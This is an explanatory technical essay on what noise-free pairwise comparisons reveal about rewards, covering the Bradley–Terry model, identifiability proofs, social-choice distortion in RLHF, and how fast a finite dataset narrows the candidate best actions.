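# Learning from noise-free pairwise comparisons: what exact preferences reveal and what a finite dataset can recover

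## Pairwise comparisons and what it means to remove the noise

Learning from pairwise comparisons means working out which of several options is best, or how they rank, from answers to questions of the form "which of these two is better?". Psychologists and statisticians have studied it since the 1920s, and it is now used in ranking, recommendation systems and training language models on human preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a calibrated score.

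The learner chooses among K actions, which can be anything a judge can compare, such as the arms of a bandit (a slot machine with several levers, used as a simple model of decision-making under uncertainty) or a language model's responses to a prompt. Each action a has a true reward r(a) that the learner never sees. The learner receives N comparisons, each consisting of two actions and a label that names the winner, and has to find the action with the highest reward. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran et al., 2024) studies this problem, with the two actions in every pair drawn independently from one fixed distribution before the learner starts.

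Real labels contain errors, and much of the theory concerns how many labels a learner needs to average out the errors. The noise-free setting instead assumes a comparison oracle, an idealised judge that always names the action with the higher true reward. If the learner still cannot find the best action, either the dataset lacks a necessary comparison or the learner needs information that no comparison can provide.

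### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on noisy comparisons starts from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In it, the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The parameter β ≥ 0 measures the judge's consistency. At β = 0 the judge picks each action with probability 1/2, and as β grows the judge more reliably picks the action with the higher reward. One derivation of the formula assumes that the judge perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever action looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly σ.

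The literature has several names for β. Agnihotri and colleagues call it "deliberateness". Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) call it a rationality constant in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses "rationality parameter" and "inverse temperature". Some papers divide by a noise scale instead of multiplying by β, so a large value of that scale means a noisy judge.

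In a small example, actions A, B and C have hidden rewards 2, 1 and 0. A fourth action, D, also has a reward, but no comparison includes it. The table gives the probability that the better action wins, with two extra rows for pairs with nearly or exactly equal rewards.

| Pair | Reward gap | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 1 |
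| A and C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| a near-tie | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.512 | 1 |
| a tie | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column is the noiseless limit, where the probability is 1 for every pair with a gap, however small. Pairs with smaller gaps need a larger β to get close to that limit. For A and B, β = 5 gives fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred, while a pair with a gap of 0.01 needs a β of about 460 to reach one in a hundred. No finite β achieves this for every possible pair, because the gap can always be smaller. The probabilities for A–B and A–C differ at β = 1 and β = 5 but are both 1 in the last column, so exact answers give the order of the rewards without their size.

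Even when the judge is noisy, the formula leaves two things about the rewards undetermined. The first is their zero point, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no difference and so no probability. The second is their scale, which can't be separated from β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) explains that binary answers identify only the gap relative to the noise. If A beats B 73.1 percent of the time, β times the gap is 1, but the gap could be 1 with β = 1, or 0.2 with β = 5. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) partly resolves this by putting the same pair of items to several judges, which fixes their values of β relative to one another but leaves the common scale unknown.

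### Three things called noise

The word "noise" covers at least three different defects in preference data, and letting β go to infinity removes only one of them.

β measures how consistently a judge answers. A judge asked the same question twice may give different answers, most often when the two actions are close in value. The effect can be large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a fixed scoring model to label 300,000 pairs of language-model responses twice, once by always choosing the response with the higher score and once by sampling from the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 in the scoring model's own units. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6 percent of the pairs. Slips also make a judge inconsistent, but they can be equally likely however close the actions are. For example, one of the simulated judges in B-Pref has β →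 ∞ but then flips each answer with probability 0.1.

A judge can also be mistaken about the reward. Agnihotri and colleagues model this with a separate parameter, λ, which they call "knowledgeability". In their model, the true reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ. The judge answers according to a personal estimate of θ, which is drawn once and then stays fixed. Each weight in the estimate varies around its true value with standard deviation 1/λ, so the estimate approaches the truth as λ goes to infinity. If β goes to infinity while λ stays finite, the judge's answers become perfectly consistent with an estimate that may be wrong.

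If A and B in the running example have one feature each, the judge misjudges their rewards independently. With λ = 1, about 24 percent of judges believe that B is better than A. With λ = 10, only about one in a trillion do. In the limit β → ∞, judges with this belief choose B every time. The dataset from a consistently wrong judge contains no contradictions and looks exactly like one from a perfect judge. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a consistently wrong judge by adding a fixed vector to the true reward weights and having the resulting "biased teacher" label pairs deterministically. The longer the added vector, the more of the teacher's labels contradict the true reward.

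People also disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses a corpus of 10,461 comparisons in which crowdworkers and screened experts each labelled every item twice. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual items, although they ranked the six language models in the same order. Neither group may have been mistaken, because two reasonable people can want different things from an answer. When they do, no single r is correct for both.

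Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person can produce the same statistics. The judge described earlier, who perceives each reward with a Gumbel error, is inconsistent if they draw fresh errors for every question. Suppose each person in a large population instead draws the errors once and keeps them for life. Each person is then perfectly consistent, but people differ from one another, and the share of the population that prefers A to B is still σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). Pooling one answer from each of many people can't distinguish these two cases, but asking the same person the same question again can. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ in type, pairwise preferences alone do not identify the mix of types, and rankings of three or more responses are needed.

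An exact comparison, as the term is used from here on, is therefore a strong idealisation. It requires a single true reward and a judge who knows it (λ → ∞) and always acts on it (β → ∞, and no slips).

### Two routes to exact answers

The simplest way to get exact answers is to define the reward in a simulation and have a program compare the rewards of the two options. Lee and colleagues call this program the "oracle" teacher, and earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning often tested its methods only with this kind of teacher. Aouad and colleagues do the same for language models, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth. The labels are then exact with respect to that model's scores, which is enough for the experiment whether or not the scores match what any person wants.

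Repetition is the other route. If every reply is independent and correct with probability at least p > 1/2, a judge's majority answer over many repeats is almost surely right. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) gives a convenient form of this old argument: to make all of N comparisons correct with probability at least 1 − δ, put each question r times, where r is the smallest odd number with

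r ≥ log(N/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

For the three pairs among A, B and C at β = 1, the weakest pair has p = 0.731. Asking about each pair r = 55 times, or 165 questions in all, is enough to keep the total failure probability to 1 percent. At β = 5, 13 repeats per pair are enough. These figures are cautious, and a bound in *Sorting with Predictions* (2023) lowers the 55 to 48. For a long list, other methods need fewer questions than repeating every comparison. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) notes that repetition takes on the order of n log² n questions for n items, whereas a 1994 algorithm by Feige and colleagues takes only on the order of n log n.

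A majority vote removes only inconsistency, and this limit matters more than the number of votes it needs. A judge who mistakenly believes that B is better than A will say so 55 times out of 55. A vote across different people converges on what most of them prefer, but these majority preferences may not form a consistent ranking. For example, if three people rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

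Close pairs also need many repeats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p approaches 1/2 as the gap shrinks, so the number of repeats given by the formula grows as one over the square of the gap. A pair with a gap of 0.01 at β = 1 would take roughly 456,000 questions at the same level of confidence. Repeats also require being able to ask again. Preference datasets for language models often hold a single comparison per prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues remark, and a majority vote over one comparison returns the original answer.

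Neither raising β nor repeating the comparison can resolve an exact tie. When r(A) = r(B), the formula gives σ(0) = 1/2 for every β, because β multiplies zero, and each repetition is another coin flip. In the noiseless limit of the Bradley–Terry model, the judge is therefore certain about every unequal pair and indifferent about every equal one. Studies differ in how they record this indifference. Aouad and colleagues break exact ties at random. B-Pref includes a variant in which the judge labels two behaviours as equally good when their rewards differ by less than a threshold. If a dataset records only a winner and a loser, the label on a tied pair is random but looks like a preference, even though the judge made no error.

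### What developers train on comparisons

A reward model is a trained function that gives each action a single score. For language models, it is usually a transformer with one extra output for the score. Training lowers the average of −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser) over the dataset. The loss on each pair keeps falling as the winner's score rises further above the loser's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

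A preference model takes two actions together and predicts which wins, without having to score either. It estimates the probability of preferring one response to another in a given context, which Pukdee and colleagues define directly from the distribution of comparisons, without rewards. A preference model is more general than a reward model because it can represent the cycle in the three-voter example, which no assignment of single scores can reproduce.

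A policy specifies the probability that the learner chooses each action. The KL-regularised policy maximises expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. The divergence term penalises moving away from what the model did before. In closed form, the probability of an action is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r(a)/τ). With τ = 1 and a reference policy that picks A, B and C equally often, the probabilities are 0.665 for A, 0.245 for B and 0.090 for C. Multiplying all three rewards by ten gives A almost all the probability, although the order of the rewards has not changed.

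Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the closed form and treats τ times the log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy as the response's score. Training then lowers the same loss used to train a reward model, with these implicit scores in place of the reward model's scores.

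Removing the noise leaves three questions. What would unlimited exact answers determine about the rewards and the best action? If the learner has only N answers about some of the actions, which actions can it rule out, and which remain possible? And how do reward models, preference models and policies trained on those answers treat an action like D, which was in none of the comparisons?

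## Identification proofs: what unlimited exact comparisons determine

A judge who compares every pair of K actions exactly gives the learner a complete ranking. The action that beats all the others has the highest reward. If several actions tie for the top, each of them is optimal. Repeating a comparison adds no information, because an exact judge always gives the same answer.

The ranking determines the rewards only up to a strictly increasing transformation. Let g be any strictly increasing function, so that g(x) > g(y) whenever x > y. Then r(A) > r(B) exactly when g(r(A)) > g(r(B)), so a judge with rewards g(r) gives the same answer on every pair as a judge with rewards r. Conversely, if two reward functions produce the same answers on every pair, including the same ties, then matching their values in order gives a strictly increasing function from one to the other. Exact answers on separate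 actions thus provide ordinal information (which action is better) but no cardinal information (by how much).

### The same answers can call for different decisions

In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Moving B's reward anywhere between 0 and 2 changes none of the exact answers, but it changes what a learner should do in some situations. The table uses τ = 1 and a reference policy that picks the three actions equally often. Its last two columns compare getting B for certain with a fair coin toss between A and C.

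| Rewards of A, B, C | KL-regularised policy | B for certain | A or C by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1.9, 0) | (0.490, 0.444, 0.066) | 1.9 | 1 |
| (2, 0.1, 0) | (0.778, 0.116, 0.105) | 0.1 | 1 |

A learner who assumed (2, 1, 0) when the truth was (2, 1.9, 0) would choose B little more than half as often as the correct policy does. It would also value B the same as a coin toss between A and C, which is actually worth almost a full point less. If the truth were (2, 0.1, 0), the coin toss would be better than B. As τ goes to zero, the policies in all three rows put all their probability on A, so a learner who only wants the best action does not need to know the gaps.

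Gaps also matter when a learner has to trade one prompt against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two policies that differ on only two prompts. One policy gives the better response to prompt 1 and the worse response to prompt 2, and the other does the reverse. Two people who agree about which responses are better produce identical comparison data, but they want different policies if one cares more about prompt 1 and the other cares more about prompt 2. Any method that uses only this data returns the same policy for both people, which is wrong for one of them. This problem doesn't arise if the learner can pick the best response to each prompt separately, but it does when the available policies force a compromise, for example because a model is too small to do well on everything.

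### Comparing sequences of moves

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether missing information matters. It models a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to everything the learner would observe with unlimited data. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these groups form the invariance partition of f. No amount of data from f can distinguish two members of a group. What the learner wants to compute, such as the best action, is another function g of the reward function. The data are sufficient for g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

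With three actions and exact answers on every pair, the partition has 13 groups, one for each of the six strict rankings and seven rankings with ties. All members of a group have the same best action, so the data are enough to find it. But the data don't determine the KL-regularised policy, because members of the same group can have different ones, as the table showed.

Skalse and colleagues apply this test to trajectories, which are sequences of states and moves. Each transition from one state to the next has a reward, and a trajectory's return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. A whole trajectory counts as one action here, and its return is the reward that the judge compares. Unlike separate actions, trajectories share transitions, so the answer about one pair constrains the answers about other pairs.

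The table lists what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined. "Bradley–Terry" means the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β (the paper calls this Boltzmann noise). In every row, the rewards of transitions that can never occur are also undetermined. Where the judge sees only full trajectories, so are the rewards of transitions that the learner can never reach from a starting state.

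| What the judge compares | Answers | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Bradley–Terry | Nothing else |
| Fragments of any length | Exact | At least the scale; at most any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
| Full trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Potential shaping with the same value at every starting state |
| Full trajectories | Exact | At least this shaping and the scale, possibly more |
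| Lotteries over full trajectories | Exact | This shaping and the scale |

With Bradley–Terry answers about fragments, the learner recovers every relevant reward exactly, because the comparisons include a single transition against an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the transition has reward R, it wins with probability p = σ(βR). The learner finds p by repeating the comparison without limit, then solves for R = log(p/(1 − p))/β. The empty fragment sets the zero point and the known β sets the scale, which are the two things that Bradley–Terry comparisons of ordinary actions leave undetermined.

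Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. These terms cancel along a trajectory, except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, all returns shift by −k and no comparison changes. Failing to detect this shaping does no harm, because shaping also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

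For exact comparisons of fragments, the theorem only bounds the ambiguity from above and below, and some environments reach each bound. How much cardinal information the learner gets depends on which sums the judge can compare. Suppose one fragment consists of transition x twice and another consists of transition y once. If the judge prefers the second, then r(y) > (1 + γ)r(x), which constrains the relative size of the rewards as well as their order. An environment with many such combinations can determine the rewards up to scale, but one with few gives the learner little more than a ranking.

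Noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons are therefore less ambiguous than exact comparisons of the same fragments. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise. If a judge gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time regardless of the gap between the fragments, the win rate is 0.9 for every pair, and the errors carry no information about the size of the gap.

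### When exact answers miss the best policy

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) constructs two environments in which unlimited exact comparisons fail to identify even the optimal policy. The judge compares trajectory segments of equal length by partial return, the sum of the rewards within a segment.

In one environment, the learner chooses between a safe move, which always earns 0, and a risky move, which earns either r_win or −10 with equal probability. An exact judge comparing the three possible outcomes ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last for any positive r_win. The average reward of the risky move is (r_win − 10)/2, which is 0.5 if r_win is 11 and −0.5 if r_win is 9. The learner should take the risk in the first case and play safe in the second, but the judge's comparisons are the same in both.

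The other environment involves no chance. The learner can quit immediately or take a two-step detour and then finish, and the judge compares only single steps. Suppose quitting has a reward of −10. If each detour step has a reward of −4, the detour totals −8 and is the better choice. If each has a reward of −6, the detour totals −12 and the learner should quit. The judge gives the same answers in both cases, ranking a detour step above quitting and treating all detour steps as equal. Showing the judge longer segments does not solve the problem in general, because Knox and colleagues show how to build such an environment for any fixed segment length by making the detour one step longer than the segments.

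Both environments are consistent with the claim that exact answers on every pair determine the best action, because in both the learner must choose between things the judge never compared. With the risky move, the judge compared outcomes, but the learner chooses between probability distributions over outcomes. To settle that choice, the judge would have to answer a question about a gamble. With the detour, the learner chooses between whole paths, but the judge compared only steps. An exact comparison of the whole detour with quitting would settle it.

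Bradley–Terry noise would solve the case of the risky move, because the win rates determine how far apart the three outcomes are. It would not solve the case of the detour, because win rates for single steps determine only the difference in reward between a detour step and quitting. Rewards of −4 for a detour step and −10 for quitting give the same win rates as −7 and −13, but the detour is better with the first pair (−8 against −10) and quitting is better with the second (−13 against −14).

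The same problem can arise whenever paths differ in length. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step makes it +1, and the best policy changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. Since both segments in a comparison have the same length, the added reward cancels, and the win probabilities stay the same at every β.

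Knox and colleagues propose a different judge, who prefers the segment with less regret. Regret measures how far the moves in a segment fall short of optimal ones. Exact comparisons of regret do identify the optimal policies, because segments made up entirely of optimal moves have zero regret and rank above all others. In the environment with the risky move, this judge ranks winning and losing as equal, because both follow from the same decision, and ranks both above the safe move if r_win is more than 10. To rank them this way, the judge must already have worked out whether the gamble is worth taking. The proof therefore assumes that the judge has the cardinal information the learner lacks and can recognise optimal behaviour.

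### Lotteries recover the gaps

The learner can also put the gamble directly to a judge who evaluates it by expected reward. Suppose A is the best action and C the worst. The learner asks whether the judge prefers B for certain, or a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise. An exact judge chooses B if

r(B) > q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(C),

and the answer switches at q* = (r(B) − r(C))/(r(A) − r(C)). For rewards (2, 1, 0) the switch comes at q* = 0.5, and for (2, 1.9, 0) at q* = 0.95. The learner can find it by repeated halving. It asks about q = 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten exact answers locate q* to within one part in a thousand. Doing this for every action between the best and the worst places them all on a common scale from 0 to 1.

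John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences between lotteries determine a utility function up to its zero point and its unit. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on lotteries over trajectories applies this result to rewards for individual transitions. A policy in an environment with chance events is a lottery over trajectories, so exact comparisons of policies provide the same kind of information. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites the matching theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling, and redistributing reward among the possible results of a move without changing its average.

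Even exact comparisons of lotteries don't determine the unit of reward. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) give the same answer to every lottery question, but for a fixed τ they lead to very different KL-regularised policies. A model trained on exact comparisons therefore has to get its reward scale from the training procedure. Exact comparisons can also provide cardinal information without lotteries. When actions share features, comparing many different actions can narrow down the direction of the reward weights.

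### How much information the errors carry

A Bradley–Terry judge's errors provide the information about gaps. The gap is smaller when the better action wins 73 percent of the time than when it wins 99 percent of the time. The Fisher information I measures how much one answer contributes to an estimate of the gap Δ. After n answers, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(nI).

For a single answer, p = σ(βΔ) is the probability that the better action wins, and its derivative with respect to Δ is βp(1 − p). The Fisher information of a yes-or-no answer is the square of this derivative divided by the variance of the answer, p(1 − p):

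I(Δ) = (βp(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = β²p(1 − p).

Raising β increases the factor β², which reflects how sensitive the win rate is to the gap. It also makes errors rarer, so the factor p(1 − p) eventually shrinks like e^(−βΔ), much faster than β² grows. Setting the derivative of their product with respect to β to zero gives βΔ(2p − 1) = 2, so βΔ ≈ 2.4, where the better action wins about 92 percent of the time. The table shows the consequences for a gap of 1.

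| β | Chance that one answer names the better action | Fisher information about the gap | Answers needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.059 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.439 | about 230 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.166 | about 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | about 22,000 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

The most informative β depends on the gap and is about 24 for a gap of 0.1, so a judge who is almost exact on clear cases can still be informative about close ones. The calculation also assumes the learner knows β. Otherwise, the win rate identifies only the product βΔ.

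*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a method for choosing which teacher to ask. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible reward weights. Before each question, it calculates which teacher's answer is expected to improve that distribution most. When the learner's estimate of the gap between two items is very uncertain, or favors neither item, the most consistent teacher is the best choice. When the estimate is fairly narrow and already shows which item is better, a less consistent teacher provides more information.

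The method was tested in a simulated restaurant-recommendation task. Each restaurant was scored on cleanliness, spiciness and whether it was vegan-friendly, and the hidden weights on these features were between −10 and 10. The learner could ask any of 21 teachers, whose consistency, β, was evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and it made 100 random comparisons in each of 100 runs. Choosing teachers by expected improvement gave more accurate weights than always asking the most consistent teacher, choosing teachers at random or always using β = 1. The preferred β fell during a run because the learner first needed to find which restaurant was better and then by how much.

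The scale of the rewards makes this result less paradoxical than it sounds. With features up to 10 and weights up to 10, two restaurants often differ by 20 points or more, so a teacher with β = 4 almost never makes a mistake. Always asking that teacher is nearly the same as using an exact oracle. The simulation also gives the learner every teacher's β in advance and assumes that the teachers share one reward function, so every error is informative.

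### Signals of strength other than errors

A judge's response times can provide information about gaps, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses these times in a method based on a version of the diffusion model from psychology. In that model, a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate v, which grows with the gap, until the total reaches a threshold a for one option or the other. If the noise has unit variance, the person chooses the better option with probability σ(2av), and the average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av).

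When a preference is strong, the choice is nearly certain, so further choices reveal almost nothing about the gap. The decision time is then close to a/v, so doubling the rate v still roughly halves the time. The paper therefore finds that response times help most on questions where people have strong preferences. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, adding response times sped up the search for the best option under a fixed budget. The running time of a program that compares two stored rewards doesn't reveal the gap, because it doesn't depend on it.

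Asking people how strongly they prefer one option, rather than only which one they prefer, can make a ranking less accurate. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compares graded answers, such as "strongly prefer" and "somewhat prefer", with the same answers reduced to a winner and a loser. In both cases, the learner ranks items by their total scores. With enough comparisons, the binary version makes fewer ranking errors, and the ratio of its error rate to the graded version's goes to zero.

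Much of this result comes from the model's assumption that the gap affects who wins but that, once the winner is fixed, the stated strength does not depend on the gap. "Strongly" is then as likely after a close call as after an easy one, so the grades add variation but no information. In the simplest case, where the strength is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the model's formulas imply that graded answers need about 11 percent more comparisons than binary answers to rank a close pair equally well. This argument does not apply if people's grades do depend on the gap.

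Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They treated differences between each user's ratings as graded comparisons and used 70 percent of the comparisons for each pair of films to predict the rest. Counting wins predicted the held-out preferences more accurately than adding up rating differences. However, the test measured only which film a user preferred, and a majority count is a natural predictor of that. The test doesn't show whether rating differences would help estimate the size of a preference.

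### What noise costs a learner who needs only the ranking

The benefits of noise described so far apply to measuring gaps. For a learner who needs only to know which of two actions is better, a more consistent judge is always at least as useful. For any given gap, the learner could randomly flip exact answers to reproduce those of a noisier judge, but it cannot undo the flips in noisy answers. In the running example, one exact answer per pair replaces the 55 repeats needed at β = 1 to make the whole ranking reliable. The table in the discussion of Fisher information shows the same conflict between ranking actions and measuring gaps. Moving from β = 2.4 to β = 10 makes a single answer almost certain to be right but raises the number of answers needed to measure the gap about a hundredfold.

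This reply holds only if the judge directly compares every pair that matters. Suppose the judge compares A with C and B with C, but never A with B. If the judge is noisy with β = 1, unlimited repeats give win rates against C of 0.881 for A and 0.731 for B. The learner converts these rates into gaps of 2 and 1 above C and concludes that A is better than B. If the judge is exact, A and B both beat C every time, so the learner can't tell which is better. Noise can therefore help the learner recover the ranking itself when comparisons are missing, provided that the noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the learner can repeat each question many times.

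### Judges who want different things

All of these results assume one true reward. When exact judges differ, there may be no best action, even with complete data. In the three-voter example, known as the Condorcet paradox, each voter is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle in which every action loses to another. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this example to show that three labellers are enough to produce preferences that no reward model can capture.

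A clear majority can also lead to a poor choice, because exact answers don't show how much people care. Suppose 51 people out of 100 value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. With exact answers, A wins 51 percent of the comparisons, although B gives 96 times as much value on average. If everyone instead answers with β = 1, the 51 nearly indifferent people choose almost at random while the other 49 usually choose B, so B wins about 61 percent of comparisons. A becomes the majority choice again only when β rises above roughly 390.

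Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this loss can become. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1 and a Bradley–Terry judge's consistency β, and pool the comparisons of all users. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each user answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

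(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

once there are many alternatives. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 10 at β = 20, and for large β it grows as β/2.

The bound comes from the curvature of σ. For small β, σ(βΔ) is close to 1/2 + βΔ/4, which is linear in Δ, so the average win rate reflects the average difference in utility. For large β the curve flattens, and a person with an intense preference adds little more to the win rate than a person with a moderate one. The proof balances a small group that values one alternative at 1 against a large group that slightly prefers all the others, so that each alternative wins half of its comparisons against any other. The data then look the same whichever alternative is the valuable one, and the learner can only guess. When β is small, however, each answer is close to a coin flip, so the learner needs many more answers to measure the win rates.

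Some methods do worse than this limit. Standard *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons and then optimises a policy against it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that without further constraints this reward learning behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method that in this setting ranks alternatives by the share of comparisons they win. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda rule's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the limit above, which is about 6.4 at β = 5.

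Requiring the policy to stay close to a reference policy can make the loss grow exponentially in β. In one example, most comparisons involve a popular response c that the reference policy almost never produces. Most users mildly prefer response a to response b, but a tiny minority loves b, which makes b beat c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. Since the policy can't move far enough towards c, it gives almost everyone b, the response they like least.

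Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other permitted policy, rather than fitting a single reward. In the Condorcet example it chooses A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the general limit, even when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. That guarantee also weakens as β grows. For fully deterministic choices, earlier work in voting theory found that even randomised methods can lose a factor that grows with the square root of the number of alternatives.

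## Counting proofs: which actions a finite dataset can rule out

Unlimited exact comparisons identify the best action because every pair eventually comes up. A real dataset stops after N comparisons, and some pairs, or even some actions, never appear in it. The simplest way to work out what such a dataset establishes is to treat the actions as unrelated items, so that comparing A with B gives no information about C. Shared features can let a learner rule out an action that the judge never saw, but without them the learner has only a record of wins and losses.

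### The candidate set

Agnihotri and colleagues explain in an appendix which actions could still be the best, given a dataset of an exact judge's comparisons. The candidate set contains every action that doesn't occur in the dataset and every action that occurs but has never lost. The learner can discard all the others, because an action that has lost even once is worse than the action that beat it.

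No smaller set than the candidates, the actions that never lost, is guaranteed to contain the best action. If we raise any candidate's reward above all the others, every recorded answer stays correct because that candidate never lost. So at least one reward function fits the whole dataset and makes that candidate the best action. In the comparison graph, where arrows run from winners to losers, the candidates are the nodes with no incoming arrow. Chains of arrows don't shrink the set further. If A beat B and B beat C, a learner can infer that A is better than C, but C has already been ruled out by losing to B.

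In the running example, the dataset contains all three pairs among A, B and C. B and C have each lost a comparison, A has never lost, and D does not appear, so the candidates are A and D. Repeating the three comparisons a thousand times would not rule out D, but one comparison of A with D would leave only one candidate. If the dataset contained only A–C and B–C, the candidates would be A, B and D.

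A and D both remain in the candidate set, but the set records only which actions could be the best, not how likely each one is. If all four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each action starts with a 1/4 chance of being the best. Comparisons among the other three actions leave D's chance at 1/4 and raise A's to 3/4.

The construction also requires all rewards to differ. If two actions tie for the highest reward and the dataset records a random winner for each comparison between them, each can lose once to the other, and the rule then discards both.

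### How fast the set shrinks

Each comparison draws its two actions independently from a fixed distribution μ. If μ is uniform over the K actions, a particular pair of different actions appears with probability 2/K² per comparison. With probability 1/K, the draw pairs an action with itself and provides no information.

Rank the actions from best (1) to worst (K). The action at rank k loses whenever it meets one of the k − 1 better actions, which happens with probability 2(k − 1)/K² per comparison. The chance that it is still a candidate after N comparisons is therefore

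(1 − 2(k − 1)/K²)^N,

and adding this up over all ranks gives the expected size of the candidate set. The table does this for K = 10.

| Comparisons N | Distinct actions seen | Candidates left | Chance that the second-best action is still a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 153 | 10.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

After 20 comparisons, the judge has usually seen every action, but about three, mostly strong ones, remain candidates for the best. The worst of the ten remains a candidate in only 2 percent of datasets, because almost any opponent beats it. The second-best remains one in about two thirds of datasets, because only the best action beats it. The number of distinct actions in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether the learner can identify the best one.

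Each comparison has one loser, so N comparisons rule out at most N actions. With K = 1,000 actions and N = 20 random comparisons, about 980 candidates remain.

### How many random pairs are enough

Agnihotri and colleagues' Lemma A.2 gives a sample size for an exact judge (β and λ both infinite). Under uniform sampling, the best action is the only remaining candidate with probability at least 1 − ε if

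N ≥ K² ln K / ε.

For any other μ, the requirement is on the order of ln K / (μ_min² ε), where μ_min is the probability of drawing the least likely action and must be positive.

The argument for a general μ is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random purchases it takes to complete a set. Here the coupons are the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For K = 10 and uniform sampling, it takes about 220 comparisons on average to see all 45 pairs. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/ε times its average with probability at most ε. This step uses only the average and puts ε in the denominator, so for 95 percent confidence it multiplies the requirement by 20. The separate proof for uniform sampling uses several Stirling approximations, but setting μ_min = 1/K in the general formula gives the same result.

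The figure in the lemma is labelled the "minimum size" of the dataset, but the proof shows only that this size is sufficient. The learner does not even need to see every pair, because once the two worst actions have each lost to some other action, comparing them with each other makes no difference.

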